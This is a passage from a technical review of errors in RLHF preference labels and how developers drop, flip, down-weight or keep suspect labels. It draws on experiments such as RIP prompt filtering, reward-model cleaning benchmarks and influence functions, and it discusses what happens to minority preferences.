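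The observer may also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

Some of these errors cancel out. If the real and assumed sets of choices both include the person's best option, and one set contains the other, assuming too many options helps about as much as assuming too few hurts. The worst results came when the person couldn't choose the best option and had other options that the robot didn't consider. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot considered everything the person could choose. The person's choice can be the worst option the robot considers,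 so the robot infers that they want what they were trying to avoid.

Preference pairs largely avoid this problem, because the developer has a record of both responses. The problem can return if the rater read only one of them properly, or if the developer trains the policy model to imitate every winning response, because some winners were only the better of two bad responses.

### Why pooled labels still produce useful models

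Developers have trained popular assistants on pooled labels for years, so the reversals can't be the usual outcome. This makes sense if nearly everyone would prefer the same response in most comparisons. Different needs then change how much better that response is, but not which response is better. Shared mistakes do little harm if enough raters can see the errors or if the policy model rarely makes them. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, ordinary preference training improved accuracy a good deal once both models had the text they needed, which fits this explanation.

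An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that pooling labels can work well on average and still fail badly on certain prompts. Half of the labels in HH-RLHF record which response was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested how often each model agreed with raters about helpfulness, and how often it preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

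| Training labels | Agreement on helpfulness | Harmful response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Pooling lowered performance by only about four points on ordinary prompts, but the pooled model chose the harmful response a quarter of the time on jailbreaks, where the two sets of instructions conflict. A developer who measured only average helpfulness would hardly notice the problem.

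Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom of the range instead of the middle. In the better of two versions, this cut harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% and left agreement on helpfulness at 66.2%. The method penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike, so it depends on those raters being in the data and offers little protection against an error that almost every rater misses.

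## Should a suspect label be dropped, flipped, down-weighted or kept?

Developers who suspect a label is misleading can drop the pair, flip the label, give it less weight, change the prompt or leave the data alone. Each option suits some causes of misleading labels but worsens the problems that other causes create.

| Action | Cause it assumes | Harm if the cause is different |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the prompt | The prompt is unclear or useless | The model loses hard but clear prompts |
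| Rewrite the prompt | The prompt lacks context that someone can supply | The new prompt may not match what the user meant |
| Drop the pair | The label is wrong, or neither response deserved to win | The data loses correct labels |
| Flip the label | The rater picked the worse response | A correct label becomes a wrong one |
| Give the label or rater less weight | Some labels or raters are less reliable | A careful minority loses influence |
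| Keep the disagreement as data | Raters disagree for valid reasons | Mistakes stay in the data |

Most methods don't establish whether a bad label came from the prompt, the model or the rater. They score each pair and act on the pairs with the worst scores. Some of these methods improve training, but that doesn't show that they found the cause.

If a developer rewrites the coffee question to include the user's hypertension, someone has to rate the responses again, because labels from raters who had pictured a healthy stranger no longer apply. The rewriter also has to know what the user meant. When Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite unclear quiz questions with the listed answer in view, their classifier still called between 14% and 36% of the new versions underspecified. Rewriting a question to fit the listed answer can also hide a mistake in that answer. One question asks for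 the richest club "in the championship". GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key lists Manchester City. The Championship is English football's second division, and Manchester City were in the first when the dataset came out, so a rewrite that makes the key correct probably has to change what the question asks.

### RIP blames the prompt

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, introduce a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which drops whole prompts. They reason that an unclear prompt forces the model to guess, so some of its responses will be poor and their quality will vary widely. Their main experiment has four steps:

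1. Llama 3.1 8B, the policy model, writes 64 responses to each of 20,000 opening messages from WildChat.
2. A reward model called ArmoRM scores them. The best response and the worst become a preference pair.
3. RIP drops the prompt if the worst response is in the bottom half of all the worst responses, by either score or length. It also drops the prompt if the gap between the best and worst scores is in the top half.
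4. The policy model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Only 4,538 prompts remained. The experiment with the larger Llama 3.3 70B started with 40,000 prompts and 32 responses to each. The table includes two alternatives tried on the smaller model. One kept every prompt but replaced the worst response with a less bad one, from the 25th percentile. The other used Llama 3.1 405B to select the useful prompts.

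| Training | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, before training | – | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| 70B, all prompts | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |
| 8B, before training | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| 8B, all prompts | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, all prompts, less bad response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| 8B, prompts chosen by a language model | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
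| 8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

On Arena-Hard, the 70B model scored 67.5 before any of this training, 70.5 after training on all the prompts and 82.9 after training on the filtered ones. The filter therefore accounts for 12.4 points of the 15.4-point rise reported in the paper's abstract, which is still a large gain from less than half the data. AI judges score all three benchmarks, but a bias towards long answers doesn't explain the 8B result on AlpacaEval 2, since RIP made that model's responses slightly shorter.

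### Were the dropped prompts bad?

A clear prompt can easily fail RIP's tests, because the tests depend on the worst of many responses. If the policy model fails at a clear but difficult task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. The reward model's mistakes also count against the prompt. If it badly underrates 2% of good responses, the chance that at least one of 64 good responses gets a low score is 73%.

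Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B rate the prompts. Both models rated 22.9% of the original prompts as low-quality, compared with 8.9% of the prompts that RIP kept. The share of unsafe prompts, meaning those that at least one of the two models refused to answer, fell from 12.3% to zero. If these shares hold for all 20,000 prompts, about 27% of the prompts that RIP dropped were low-quality and 16% were unsafe, so more than half were neither. This estimate may overstate the number of good prompts, because the two models sometimes missed poor ones.

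The researchers also looked at groups of dropped prompts. One group had 804 unclear prompts, which were fragments of film scripts with no instructions. But another had 646 clear requests for a very short reply to a message, and the rejected responses were short because the user had asked for that. A third had 466 prompts, mostly for comic stories about fictional characters, that the policy model was reluctant to write. Yu and colleagues say that RIP also removes pairs with incorrect preferences, though they give no figure. In the WildChat experiments the reward model chose the preferred responses, so any incorrect preference there would be the reward model's mistake.

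RIP may also work partly because it compares good responses with decent ones instead of terrible ones. In the table, using a less bad rejected response without dropping any prompts gave about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and three quarters of its gain on WildBench, but no gain on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence that the prompts matter.

RIP's results also depend on which model wrote the responses. Selecting prompts for the 70B model based on the 8B model's responses raised the Arena-Hard score only to 76.7, compared with 82.9 when the selection used the 70B model's own responses. An unclear prompt should be unclear whichever model answers it, so RIP seems partly to measure whether a prompt suits a particular model.

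On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, RIP also raised the 8B model's Arena-Hard score from 26.8 to 35.0. But the best version of the filter there didn't use the ratings. It dropped the half of the prompts with the shortest rejected responses, and a short rejected response is weak evidence that a prompt was unclear.

### Should hard prompts go?

RIP's results don't show that dropping hard prompts makes a model worse at hard tasks, though it could. On WildBench, the 8B model's score rose from 32.2 to 36.6 in mathematics and data analysis, and from 37.1 to 41.4 in coding. But keeping every prompt and using the less bad response gave 35.8 and 41.4, so dropping the prompts added very little in these subjects.

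Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, use nearly the opposite rule. They keep a prompt only if their model's response scores well below GPT-4's, because a prompt the model already handles well adds little to training. They didn't test this step separately. The two rules also have different purposes. RIP selects data for a model learning from its own responses, while Hu and colleagues wanted a reward model that could judge responses from stronger models.

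Experiments in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) may reconcile them. Training on examples that were too difficult made models worse, but among models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones benefited from a higher proportion of difficult examples, so a prompt worth dropping for one model may be worth keeping for a larger successor.

### When is it better to drop a label than to flip it?

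Suppose a filter flags 100 labels and 60 of them are wrong. Flipping all 100 leaves 20 more correct labels than wrong ones. Keeping them does the reverse, and dropping them leaves no labels of either kind. If only 40 are wrong, keeping them is best. By this count, dropping is never the best option as long as every pair has a better response. Dropping makes sense when many of the flagged pairs have no right label, for example because both responses are harmful or the prompt is nonsense.

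*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. Five of the methods for flagging bad labels had two versions, one that dropped the flagged pairs and one that flipped them. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Dropping gave a higher average score than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, and flipping did worse than leaving the data alone in 17 of 20.

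The best method overall flags a label if at least four of six public reward models disagree with it. The table shows the average scores.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs dropped | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Since dropping beat both keeping and flipping, many flagged pairs probably had no right label. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found some support for this. Many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions that gave no product data. The method that flagged these pairs was designed to find wrong labels, but it also found bad prompts. There is a similar overlap with RIP, which removes some wrong labels even though it is designed to find bad prompts.

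The scores may overstate how well this method works, because the reward model that gave them may share preferences with the six that flagged pairs. GPT-4o also rated responses from the model trained on the remaining pairs at least as good as the original model's in 65–77% of cases. This range counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%. There is also no comparison with dropping the same number of pairs at random.

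The benchmark also tested rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for randomly flipped labels. On the uncleaned datasets, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO all four times. It might have scored higher with a different assumed flip rate, but the result doesn't suggest that random flips were the main problem.

Flipping can work if the filter is accurate enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) flips a label when two reward models both disagree with it. People who checked a sample agreed with 92% of these flips, compared with 57% of the flips from an older single reward model. Per 100 flips, that means correcting 92 labels and spoiling 8 with the two models, versus correcting 57 and spoiling 43 with the older one, a net gain small enough that a developer could reasonably decide not to flip.

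### Which labels harm the reward model?

Instead of asking whether a label looks wrong, a developer can estimate whether it makes the reward model worse. Influence functions estimate how the error on a small trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the trusted set's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss)

A gradient lists how a loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. If training on the pair and training on the trusted set would move the parameters in similar directions, the influence is negative, which means that the pair reduces the error, while a positive influence means that the pair increases the error.

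Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried this on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. With a trusted set in which the better responses were also concise, the method ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other ranking methods. The method did so 71% of the time when labels were flipped to favour sycophantic responses.

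They then left the original labels alone and had people check the 100 with the most harmful influence.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method finds wrong labels much more often than chance, but deleting all 100 would also remove 38 correct ones. Flipping them would correct 47 but make 38 correct ones wrong. It would be better to have someone check them, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) proposed using the method to help experts decide which labels to inspect first. In the random sample, 13% of labels were wrong, which is far below the earlier estimate of 39% for HH-RLHF, even allowing for the small sample.

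A label is "harmful" here if it hurts performance on the trusted set. Min and colleagues chose concise responses for that set because they were looking for length bias, so the method could also flag a rater who sincerely prefers detail. Accuracy at finding the length-biased labels fell from 80% to 62% when the trusted set came from HelpSteer2 instead.

Finding harmful labels doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the most harmful 10% of about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. The retrained model's accuracy rose by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. The model was small, and they had left out the posts being summarised to save computation, so its scores couldn't reflect whether a summary was accurate.

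### Giving suspect labels less weight

Down-weighting is a milder form of dropping, so misjudging a label does less harm. Recent tests with artificial flips show that the weights don't always identify the wrong labels. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), with 20% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 16.9% less weight on average, and most labels were correct even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reports that its weights separated flipped pairs from clean ones at flip rates of 20% and 30%, but hardly at all at 40% on HH-RLHF.

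Errors on clear-cut pairs are much easier to find. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) down-weights only labels that contradict the model. In a simulation where raters made mistakes only on clear-cut pairs, the method flagged 95% of the wrong labels and under 1% of the correct ones. But the simulation had no raters with unusual tastes, who can also contradict the model on pairs that look clear-cut.

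### What happens to minority preferences?

Suppose again that 80 of 100 raters prefer the short coffee answer, this time purely as a matter of taste. A reward model that fits these labels learns a margin of 1.39. If a filter then drops every label that disagrees with the reward model, all 80 remaining labels favour the short answer, and training can push the margin up without limit. Flipping the 20 labels has the same effect, because all 100 labels then favour the short answer. Either way, the reward model becomes more confident and the labels no longer record that anyone disagreed.

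Dropping the whole pair avoids the false confidence but still loses the record of the disagreement. The first public release of HelpSteer2, for example, is of little use for studying what its raters disagreed about.

Average quality scores like those in Yeh and Li's benchmark don't show which users are worse off. Some research is designed on the assumption that minority labels are harmful. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, flipped random labels to simulate minority preferences and found that training deteriorated. The paper acknowledges that real minority labels are intrinsically different. Unlike random flips, labels from a group with consistently different preferences contain a pattern that a model can learn.

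*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) treats the same disagreement as the useful part of the data. To build a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps the group's labels that a general reward model disagrees with and discards the rest as generic. A majority-vote filter would do almost the reverse. The right choice depends on whether the disputed labels express real preferences or mistakes, and the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

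Keeping minority labels helps only if the model can represent the disagreement, for example by predicting a range of scores or learning different preferences for different groups. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), ordinary DPO trained on both kinds of label raised the margins for majority preferences, while those for minority preferences stayed negative and got worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that these failures accumulate, so a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

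### Recording the cause when the rater still knows it

Choosing among these actions would be easier if raters had recorded what was wrong. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) relabelled a sample of HH-RLHF using a form with two extra options, "both are good" and "both are bad". They then sorted the unreliable pairs by cause.

| Cause | Pairs on which annotators disagreed | Pairs that annotators called "both bad" |
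|---|---|---|
| Original rater's mistake | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

In one pair, the user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses offer advice. The original form required raters to pick a winner, so the label is close to random, and flipping it would not improve it. If the form had a "both are bad" option, the developer would know to drop the pair or get new responses.

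The 2% doesn't show that rater mistakes are rare, because it covers only pairs on which the new annotators disagreed. They would probably agree with one another about an obvious mistake by the original rater, so that pair would be left out. The causes are also Yeh and colleagues' own interpretations. Still, the extra options separate bad responses from close calls, which the usual form can't do.

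A "prompt unclear" option would do the same for missing context, but only if raters notice that something is missing. A rater who pictures a healthy coffee drinker may see nothing unclear about the question. Asking raters "What did you assume about the user?" might reveal more, but they would take longer to answer.

Collecting written reasons takes even longer, and the results are mixed. Writing reasons helped Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators find their own mistakes, but Wu's participants readily justified choices they hadn't made.

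Rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria, require less writing. If two raters agree that the long coffee answer is accurate but wordy and still choose differently, they probably disagree about how much wordiness matters. If they disagree about its accuracy, someone can check the answer's claims.

Min and colleagues simulated a case of the first kind, with an expert and a non-expert who weighted HelpSteer2's scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. They used influence functions to find which of the non-expert's labels conflicted with the expert's, and adjusting the non-expert's weights accordingly raised their agreement by 15.8%. The method needed as few as 50 labels from the expert.

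In the simulation, both raters gave the same scores on every criterion, which real raters wouldn't do. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study shared a rubric and still agreed poorly. A rater who dislikes an answer may also mark it down for accuracy, and a difference of taste would then appear in the rubric scores as a dispute about facts.
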